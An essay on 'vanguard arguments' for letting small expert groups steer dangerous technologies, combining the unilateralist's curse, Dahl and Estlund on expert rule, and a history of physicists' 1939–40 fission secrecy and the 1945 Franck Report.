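# Vanguard Arguments in Technology Governance and Their Historical Record

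## What a vanguard argument claims

A vanguard argument is a case for letting a few people steer a dangerous technology on behalf of everyone else, because others either cannot see the danger or cannot act on it in time. Some physicists made one in 1939 when they tried to keep results on uranium fission out of journals. Molecular biologists made one in 1974 when they asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). The founders of some of today's frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, made one when they argued that careful people should build powerful AI before others did. Most of these people were sincere and many were leading experts in their subject, but nobody had elected them.

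The political sense of "vanguard" comes from Lenin's *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), which argued that only a party "guided by the most advanced theory" could play that part, since workers left to themselves would get no further than trade unionism. Lenin quoted Engels, who had applied the word to German workers in 1874. The word can still be an accusation, as in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's essay *The Vanguardism Trap* (2026), which directs it at the rationalists, a mostly online community devoted to clear thinking. Physicists and Bolsheviks share only a form of reasoning, in which knowledge that most people lack gives a few people a special role.

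The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner uses a related term, "sociotechnical vanguards", for small groups, such as the founders of synthetic biology, that promote a vision of the future built around a new technology. These groups want the technology to arrive, whereas people who make a vanguard argument want to restrain it, or at least to ensure that the right people control it. A company that warns about AI while building it has both aims.

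### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The danger is grave, and the harm would be hard to reverse.
2. An identifiable group sees the danger sooner than other people, or understands it better.
3. Open publication and ordinary politics would be too slow to deal with it, or too leaky.
4. The group can control what happens.
5. The group will use that control for everyone, and will give it back.

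Therefore the group should steer.

Irreversibility matters because ordinary politics works by trial and error. If a government can undo the harm, waiting for the public to notice it does relatively little damage. The complaint that politics is leaky is separate from the complaint that it is slow, and harder to resolve. A slow legislature may still reach the right decision. But if public debate would itself spread the dangerous knowledge, then consulting people adds to the harm, and so does letting outsiders check whether the group was right.

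To control a technology, a group needs a chokepoint, meaning a material, skill, journal or machine that everyone needs and a few can withhold. Without one, the group can say what should happen but has little power to bring it about. Its promise to give control back needs a date or event that triggers the return, and preferably someone outside the group who can insist on it.

Debate over a vanguard argument tends to focus on the danger, because that is what the group knows about. But a group can be right about the danger and still have no good case for steering the technology, either because it has no control over the technology or because nobody can safely trust it with control.

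*Estlund on Epistocracy* lays out the three steps of an older and broader argument for rule by experts: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. A vanguard argument is narrower because it concerns one technology for a limited time. Its proponents need not believe that ordinary people are incompetent, only that they are late to understand the technology.

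### Four ways of acting on it

The cheapest option is to withhold knowledge. Scientists who find something dangerous keep it to themselves and ask others to do the same. This takes little money and no law, but everyone who could make the same discovery has to go along. A single refusal can end the arrangement, as happened among physicists in 1939 when Frédéric Joliot decided to publish.

A profession can also regulate itself by agreeing which experiments its members may do and under what precautions, as biologists did at the Asilomar conference in 1975. The profession has real influence over researchers because its members edit the journals and sit on the committees that award grants, but it has much less influence over anyone who doesn't need to publish or win grants.

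Advisers tell a president or a ministry what they know, but formally leave the decision to the official. Advising is easier to reconcile with democracy than anything else a vanguard can do, and officials can ignore the advice.

Or the group can build the technology before careless or hostile people do. This gives it direct influence over the technology, but it also adds another builder to the race and may hasten the danger that led the group to act.

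### One dissenter is enough

A dangerous discovery made by several laboratories can be likely to get out even if each laboratory will probably withhold it. Suppose five laboratories have made the same discovery, and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%. With ten laboratories, that chance rises to about 89%. To reduce the risk among five laboratories to 20%, each would have to cut its own chance of publishing to about 4.4%.

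*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the chance that an individual agent will approve a harmful initiative. Each of N agents cares only about the common good, estimates the initiative's value with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value V* is negative, each agent wrongly approves the initiative with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors. The probability that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

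If agents' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an initiative's true value is −1, one agent acting alone goes wrong about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about one half, and with five it is 58%. The risk rises even though no agent in the model is selfish or leans toward action, because the agent with the largest overestimate decides for everyone.

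The 67% figure depends heavily on the laboratories being independent. Laboratories that read the same papers and talk to each other make similar mistakes, which lowers the figure toward 20%. Competition raises it. If fear of losing priority increases each laboratory's chance of publishing from 20% to 40%, the chance that at least one publishes rises to 92%.

The curse also works in reverse. When any member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and five members who each have a 20% chance of wrongly objecting will stop a good project 67% of the time. People usually invoke the curse against the rogue who publishes, but it also applies to a group that decides to build a dangerous technology first, and vanguards seem to worry about it less than they should. Such a group acts on its own estimate of how much good it will do, and if several groups make that estimate,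 those that go ahead will tend to be the ones that guessed too high.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that anyone in this position should become less ready to act alone. The members can pool their evidence, or each can estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it bad. In one version of the model, two agents who reason this way should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. The members can also defer to a rule. Even letting the tallest person decide removes most of the damage, and a majority vote does better. Bostrom and colleagues cite the biologists' moratorium of 1974 as an example of a group setting up its own procedure. A forum reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, fairly points out that agents are not inherently subject to the curse, and that someone who allows properly for error can escape much of it.

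None of this settles who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues raised a case in which three agents could act and two of them want to, but nearly all of the millions of people the decision would affect oppose it. They left the question open.

### Experts who advise

Advisers have a different difficulty, which is that someone else holds the power. The standard account of how they gain influence anyway is the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization* (Haas, 1992). It defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They need not be natural scientists, although *Re-thinking Epistemic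 Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later research had treated them as if they were.

Experts' influence comes from officials' uncertainty. A government that does not understand the chemistry of the ozone layer cannot work out where its interests lie, so it asks people who do understand it, and their answer reflects their wider view of the world. If some of these experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can last well beyond the original question. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes this for nuclear arms control. Leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations of one came partly from the theories and models of an American community of experts.

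Haas cautioned that how far states follow such a network still depends heavily on who holds power. He concluded from a study of postwar economic planning that experts could agree only in areas well away from political disputes.

An epistemic community is not in itself a vanguard, but it comes close to being one when officials can no longer judge its advice and can only accept it.

### Dahl's case against guardians

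The American political scientist Robert Dahl worried about that situation for more than thirty years. He borrowed Plato's term "guardians" for a minority who say they are uniquely qualified to rule.

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) sets out a good case for rule by guardians. The guardians may sincerely believe that everyone's good matters equally, and claim only that they know better how to achieve it. Their defenders can point out that people let surgeons operate on them and pilots fly them, that children have guardians, and that adults often misjudge their own interests and regret it. They can then ask why government should be different.

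Dahl replied that the analogy is flawed because a patient relies on the doctor's diagnosis but still decides whether to have the treatment. He quoted the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". A patient can also leave, but a state enforces its decisions, if necessary with prison.

Dahl's central argument is about what kind of knowledge ruling requires. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile and drew from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he deliberately chose the example that best suits the guardians, since few subjects are as complex and none has higher stakes. He then listed the questions nuclear planners have to decide, none of which physics can answer: whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a country may threaten one in order to prevent it, when it might use the weapons, against what targets, and when surrender would be better than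 going on. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small circle who made American nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and he suspected that their training might dull their moral sense.

Dahl also doubted the specialists' technical judgment. When American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics relying only on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and by the time of Dahl's lecture the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command lacked a reliable emergency power supply. Dahl argued that specialists know one thing well and otherwise rely on hunches about how the world works, which have about as good a record as Murphy's law.

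Dahl added a modern argument about risk, which he thought defeated the case for rule by guardians. It drew on a problem devised by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new influenza is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. When the same programmes are described by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600), most people choose the second. Kahneman and Tversky found that sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones.

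That conclusion seems hasty. Experts who get a puzzle about wording wrong may still estimate the risks in their own field far better than other people do, and a vanguard argument rests first on such an estimate. Dahl's argument is stronger on the separate question of how much risk to accept, and for whose benefit.

Guardians who knew enough to rule would also have to stay good. Dahl agreed with Lord Acton that power tends to corrupt, and with John Stuart Mill that people are safe from others only so far as they can protect themselves. The authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century, including Lenin's, had presented themselves as guardians of the common good. Their rulers abused their position, and they also blundered because subordinates distorted the information they passed upward. No such regime found a satisfactory way to choose guardians or dismiss bad ones. Democracies make mistakes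 too, but Dahl thought people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes, which guardianship gives them no chance to do.

Dahl distinguished authority that people delegate, and can take back, from authority that they alienate, or lose for good. Only the second is guardianship. A defender can use this distinction to argue that a physicist who withholds a manuscript is far from the rule by guardians in Plato's Republic. But people cannot easily take back control that they do not know a group has. Dahl also argued, in a passage of his 1985 book reprinted by the website Foreign Policy In Focus, that people who know too little to set safe terms for delegating have in practice alienated their authority, and that "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship".

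Dahl had no easy remedy. In a 1953 essay, he had already put atomic energy in a growing class of problems for which "traditional theories of democracy provide no rational answer". The arms-control writer Michael Krepon excerpted the essay in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016).

### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if the guardians are wise and good, it does not follow that they may rule. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but he calls the inference from knowing better to having a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate about voters' ignorance. The inference needs a further premise, that whoever knows best may coerce the rest. Estlund tested this premise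 by asking whether Catholics, if they happened to be right about what the laws should be, would be entitled to rule everyone else. He thought they plainly would not.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, held that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Qualified views include many mistaken ones but exclude, roughly, the crazy and the vicious. Because reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are, he expects no group of experts to meet this standard.

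The same essay helps distinguish the kinds of legitimacy, the accepted right to decide. Legitimacy takes more than a fair procedure, since a coin flip is fair, and more than a correct result, since a vigilante who punishes a guilty man after his acquittal still does wrong. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, because they can see that trials have some tendency to get things right. In practice, a claim to legitimacy may rest on whom the deciders consulted, how they decided, or how well things turned out. Vanguards mostly rely on results, and they have to do so before there are any.

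Defenders of guardianship have answers to Estlund. Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) argues that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", and that general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The philosopher Jason Brennan has a cleverer answer, which is the subject of *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He agrees that expertise gives nobody a right to power over others, but claims that incompetence takes such a right away, so an ignorant majority has no right to rule either.

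A vanguard has a better reply than both, because it does not need a general theory of who should rule. It can argue that the public was never going to make this decision, because by the time a legislature understands the problem, a rival government or a less careful laboratory will have published the result or built the machine. On this view, some small group will decide, and holding back is also a decision. The democratic alternative has its own difficulties. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because their use would affect people all over the world, most of whom have no vote in that state.

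The vanguard can even borrow from Estlund, who never denied that some bosses are legitimate. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he explained that the question about bosses "is not meant to be rhetorical". He also thinks that authority can rest on consent that people would be wrong to refuse, even if nobody ever asked them for it. The vanguard can then argue that people would be wrong to refuse a short and careful stewardship in an emergency.

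It might be, but Estlund's version requires that people with qualified points of view be able to see that the arrangement tends to produce good decisions, and a group working in secret can hardly show them that. The reply also depends on several factual claims, at least some of which historians can check: that there was no time, that the rival was close, that the group could control the outcome, and that it gave the control back.

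### Five questions for the record

Was the warning right? Could the group control the technology? Did the group's efforts improve the outcome? Who was the group accountable to? How did trust in the group change afterwards?

A group can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Scientists can be right about a danger but have no means of stopping it, or can run an open process to guard against something that was never going to happen. A group may answer to a legislature or a court, but it may also answer to an employer, a funder, or nobody beyond a circle of colleagues. Trust is on the list because the next group with a warning will have to address people who remember the last one.

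The question about outcomes is the hardest because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. When a disaster that scientists feared does not happen, their precautions may have worked or the danger may always have been small, and an observer can't tell which from the outcome alone. Sometimes the answer can be partly inferred from a country that took no precautions, later experiments that measured the risk, or an archive that shows how far the rival had actually got.

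Selective memory also makes the historical record hard to judge. When Bostrom and colleagues compared their own advice with history, they found what seemed to be many mavericks who had defied their peers and done good. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. One forum reply is titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues suspected that the good record might be an illusion, because the successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme, and so easier to remember. The record of vanguards is distorted in the same way. A chemist who quietly withheld a harmless result has left historians nothing to find, while the famous cases are famous because the stakes were enormous or because the participants argued about them for decades. A list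 of famous cases therefore cannot give a success rate.

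## Physicists withhold fission results, 1939–1940

The attempt to keep fission secret began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, before anyone had discovered fission. In 1933 Szilard realised that if an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike two more atoms, and the reaction would multiply and release enormous energy. He patented the idea in England the next year and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning officials of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

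Historians disagree about what the patent was for. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) treats it as an attempt to restrict how the work was used, since scientists then had no other means of doing so. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says he thinks Szilard mainly wanted military officials to notice the idea and pay for research.

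By 1935 Szilard was telling colleagues that they would need something like a conspiracy of scientists. He suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that they share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They disliked secrecy on principle and suspected that he was after money. They also thought, correctly, that the chain reactions he had in mind would not work. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", because no experiment supported him and he was looking at the wrong elements.

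Szilard eventually gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, by then in the United States, heard the news in January and telegraphed London to reinstate the patent. He had been right about the danger, but an official who ignored him in 1935 had made a reasonable judgment on the evidence available then.

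### Fermi's ten per cent

A chain reaction in uranium would need each fission to release spare neutrons, and in January 1939 nobody knew whether it did. Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy and was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, was about to investigate. Szilard asked Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi to tell him to keep the subject quiet, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!"

When Szilard and Rabi asked Fermi why he opposed secrecy, he told them that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard recalled the exchange in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. He thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Because of this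 difference, they could have disagreed about secrecy even if they had agreed on the 10%.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few able to do the same experiment. He warned that fission might lead to very dangerous bombs and suggested that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on it, but said that nothing had been decided and that he would cable if that changed. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission and asked for help for a refugee scientist, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

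The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons after one afternoon's work. Fermi's group detected them by another method. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Fermi, Szilard and Edward Teller, a Hungarian refugee like Szilard, met only afterwards to discuss whether to stop publication. Szilard and Teller wanted to stop it. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would accept the majority's view.

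When they heard about the French paper, Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that the Americans could put pressure on Joliot by continuing to withhold their results, since they would see his without sharing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

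### The cables to Paris

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends organised. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, signed a telegram proposing that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

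Support came quickly from all but the French. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help, and the organisers could expect *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, joined too. Niels Bohr doubted that fission would make a bomb or that anyone could keep it from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his own institute in Copenhagen to wait.

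Around 5 April Joliot's team cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They cited a 24 February report by Science Service, an American news agency, that the Carnegie physicists had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split atom give off some seconds later, and there were too few to sustain a chain reaction. But on 16 March another Science Service release wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie work. Joliot's team had very likely seen this release, and so believed that the Americans had already revealed the secret and taken the credit. Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie result was harmless, but Joliot's final answer was "my opinion is to publish now".

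Joliot still refused after the correction because he had other reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He also needed a strong publication record to raise money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. And he found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him. Even if every laboratory had kept to the pact, manuscripts would have been mailed around four countries, and the French doubted that these would stay out of German hands. The American government's history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), gives a simpler explanation, that Joliot refused because one American letter had already appeared in the *Physical Review*.

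Fermi and Bohr shared most of Joliot's doubts, so he is not a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse. His view that a bomb was many years off was also correct for the kind of bomb that physicists then imagined, a mass of natural uranium weighing tonnes. Nobody had yet thought seriously about separating the rare isotope uranium-235, or about plutonium. Joliot still thought a bomb was possible, and in May 1939 his team filed a patent on a uranium explosive.

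Pegram soon decided that Columbia should publish as well, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the news had spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The French overestimate was alarming because Columbia's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries.

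Weart calls this a disastrous failure, which may be slightly too strong because the general idea was already public. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a *New York Times* headline of 30 April, about a physics meeting the day before, warning that a bit of uranium "Could Wreck New York". German physicists could also count neutrons themselves. Secrecy in April 1939 would probably have caused a delay of some months, though even that might have been useful with war coming in September.

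### The second attempt

After war broke out, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States continued. In response to a letter that Szilard had drafted and Albert Einstein had signed, President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard therefore hoped that the government would step in, and he proposed paying young physicists to make up for the publications they would lose. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its rare meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

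In February, Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a paper showing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. Although he was the leading advocate of secrecy, he also used the paper as a threat. He and Einstein let the White House know that it would be published unless the government objected and took some action on uranium, which helped to produce the April meeting. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

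The next dispute was about whether to publish a measurement of carbon. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew how many neutrons it would absorb. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured the absorption and found it very small. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had chosen publication a year earlier, now asked Fermi to withhold the figure, and Fermi did.

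In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. Turner had worked out that common uranium-238, bombarded with neutrons in a reactor, would turn into a new element that could probably undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. No such effort existed yet, but Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

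On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist whom Szilard and Eugene Wigner had been lobbying.

Breit, who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, sat on a division of its National Research Council and proposed a censorship committee there. The official history dates the proposal to April, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Breit then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors would send him any uranium paper they were unsure about publishing, he would mail it to the members of his subcommittee, and they would advise whether to print it. A few people working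 on the subject could still read the withheld papers. Breit expected to publish these papers later with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit.

Within weeks American fission research had disappeared from the journals, though no law required this. Weart describes the system as the work of physicists "with no government participation". It had no government authority behind it, but Briggs, a government official, sat on Breit's subcommittee. The official history calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and notes that it was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists had gone into war work and had few papers to submit.

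### Why the second attempt held

German troops were overrunning France when Breit sent his letters, and the war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

The war had also reduced the number of people who had to agree. In 1939 the plan required physicists in four countries to withhold their results, and not all of them were convinced. By June 1940 the countries at war had imposed their own secrecy, so only the Americans still had to agree.

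American journal editors were well placed to hold back fission papers, since nearly every important physics paper in the country went through Tate's office. Tate had been willing to help in 1939 too, but he could not stop *Nature* from printing a paper sent by a French physicist. Relying on editors also solved the problem that McMillan and Abelson had exposed. Szilard could only approach people he knew were working on fission, whereas an editor would see a dangerous paper even if the physicists who wrote it did not know it was dangerous.

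Breit's standing also mattered. Szilard had no regular post and was known for badgering people, whereas Breit could write as chairman of a National Research Council committee. Editors were therefore responding to a recognised institution, and physicists who withheld a paper had some assurance that their rivals would do the same.

None of this made the physicists accountable to anyone outside their profession or made officials trust them. When Briggs planned the April 1940 meeting, he at first wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi because the matter was secret. In June he dissolved an advisory group that included them, explaining that Congress might object if money were wasted on the advice of men who were not long-standing citizens.

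### Would the carbon figure have helped Germany?

The strongest claim for the benefits of secrecy concerns graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured its neutron absorption and got a discouragingly high figure. From then on, the German project relied on heavy water, a rare form of water that also works as a moderator, and never had enough of it. Weart argues that if Fermi's lower figure had been published, the Germans might have realized theirs was too high, and the course of the war might conceivably have changed.

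Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the measurements from the original reports. Physicists express absorption as a cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, here in millibarns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Bothe let neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite, measured the typical distance L that they travelled before absorption, and calculated the absorption cross-section as

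σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the density of atoms and σₛ is the cross-section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus. He took σₛ to be 4 barns, close to the accepted value. A modern simulation gives 4.93. The low value for scattering inflated his result for absorption, which came out at 9.2 millibarns for the graphite when it should have been about 7.7. He attributed 7.5 of the 9.2 to the carbon itself. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8.

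The true figure for pure carbon is about 3.2 millibarns. Most of the difference between this and Bothe's figure came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe burned a sample and tested the ash for impurities, but the boron had escaped during burning. Fermi tried the same test that month and also found less boron than he expected. The two programmes made much the same mistakes, and Fermi's secret value of 3.0 millibarns was probably too low because of an experimental error. His colleagues raised it to 4.9 in 1942.

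The Americans had better raw material. A manufacturer in Pennsylvania had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke. The project had top wartime priority and bought enough graphite made from such coke for the first reactor, which ran in December 1942. The best German graphite had nearly five times as much boron or its equivalent. Its maker had used American coke until imports ended in January 1940. Germany was so short of coke of any kind that Hitler worried about steel production.

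Publishing Fermi's number would probably have added little to what the Germans knew. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, had already predicted 3.0 millibarns, and Bothe was testing that prediction. A published American measurement would have suggested that the fault lay in the German graphite, but Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen had worked that out by April 1941. The German army's review in February 1942 accepted that the sample contained boron and still rejected graphite, because it considered anything purer "practically impossible" to make. An earlier hint might have sent someone looking for better coke while Germany was winning, so withholding the number may have had some benefit. But the evidence contradicts the claim that withholding this single number denied Hitler a reactor.

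The McMillan and Abelson letter is a better test because it shows what happened when a dangerous result did get out. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) traces its effect in Germany. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, had been considering neptunium as an explosive. He learned from the letter that neptunium decays too quickly and that the next element, plutonium, is long-lived. The Germans therefore had the essential point of Turner's withheld paper by the summer of 1940, but they did no work on it. The army's 1942 review praised the new element's prospects in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters recorded no research on it.

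Popp and colleagues conclude that a German bomb programme "was never started". They judge that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible, though very unlikely, if a large project had begun by about mid-1940. No such project began because nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the March 1940 memorandum in which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, explained how a bomb could work. The historian Mark Walker disagrees about the scientists' motives, holding that they worked as hard as they could with the resources they had, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb would have required.

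The physicists could not have known any of this in 1940, and precautions against an unlikely catastrophe may be sensible even if they prove unnecessary. Katja Grace reached a similar judgment in a study of Szilard for MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her findings. Szilard made several important predictions that came true. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on the odds at the time, but may have made little difference because that project fell behind for unrelated reasons. The summary also describes his secrecy effort as largely ending with Joliot's refusal, which understates its success in 1940.

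### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had joined the air force, looked through American journals during the war, found no new papers on nuclear physics, and inferred that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its research, according to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. He warned that once the West had a bomb there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work.

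The evidence does not show that this letter was the origin of the Soviet bomb, as popular accounts can suggest. Stalin may never have seen it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) explains that Soviet spies had been reporting on foreign bomb research since the autumn of 1941, and that their reports contributed to the September 1942 order that restarted the work. Soviet physicists also did not need the lack of publications to conclude that a chain reaction was possible. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had already drawn that conclusion from research papers, most of them foreign. For Flerov, the lack of publications was evidence that the Americans were taking the possibility seriously.

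The same method worked on Germany, where physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Peierls read those from the first few years and concluded that Germany had no crash programme, since its best people evidently had time for other things. In the American case, Breit's committee withheld fission papers, and their absence was a sign of a programme. A total ban was easier to notice than a few missing papers would have been.

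The self-censorship campaign also had a harmful effect at home. Wellerstein considers it the most important thing Szilard did, because the habit of reviewing papers for security grew into an institution. The physicists' voluntary system became civilian government secrecy after 1940 and army secrecy by 1943. In 1945, when some of them wrote the Franck Report on the use of the bomb, they could only advise. The people who set up the early controls expected them to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, but official classification replaced it.

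## Atomic scientists as government advisers, 1945–1954

By 1945, a scientist on the bomb project who had views on how the United States should use the weapon could only write to an official and hope that someone read it. That June, after Germany's defeat and five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory did so. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, chaired the group, which included Szilard. The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text.

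In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began by saying that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". In the next sentence they described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger", of which the rest of mankind was unaware. This is a vanguard's claim to have seen the danger first, but the group drew a modest conclusion from it, asking the government to study the problem and prepare to make decisions.

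The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted an arms race and argued that no American advantage would protect the country for long. Foreign physicists already knew the basic science, so secrecy would gain a few years at most. The United States could not control the world's uranium supply, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and would surely find some. American industry could build more bombs than anyone else, but that lead might tempt a rival to strike first.

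Franck's group therefore considered an international agreement the best protection, and feared that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would ruin the chance of one. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States might still use the bomb against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. Even if an agreement was impossible, they argued, the United States should delay using the bomb, because its first use would start the arms race and a delay would lengthen the American lead.

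The Franck Report of June 1945 made a good technical forecast. It gave other countries three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years and six weeks after the first American test. The report was less accurate about politics. It said that only "lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of a treaty, which overestimated Stalin's desire for one.

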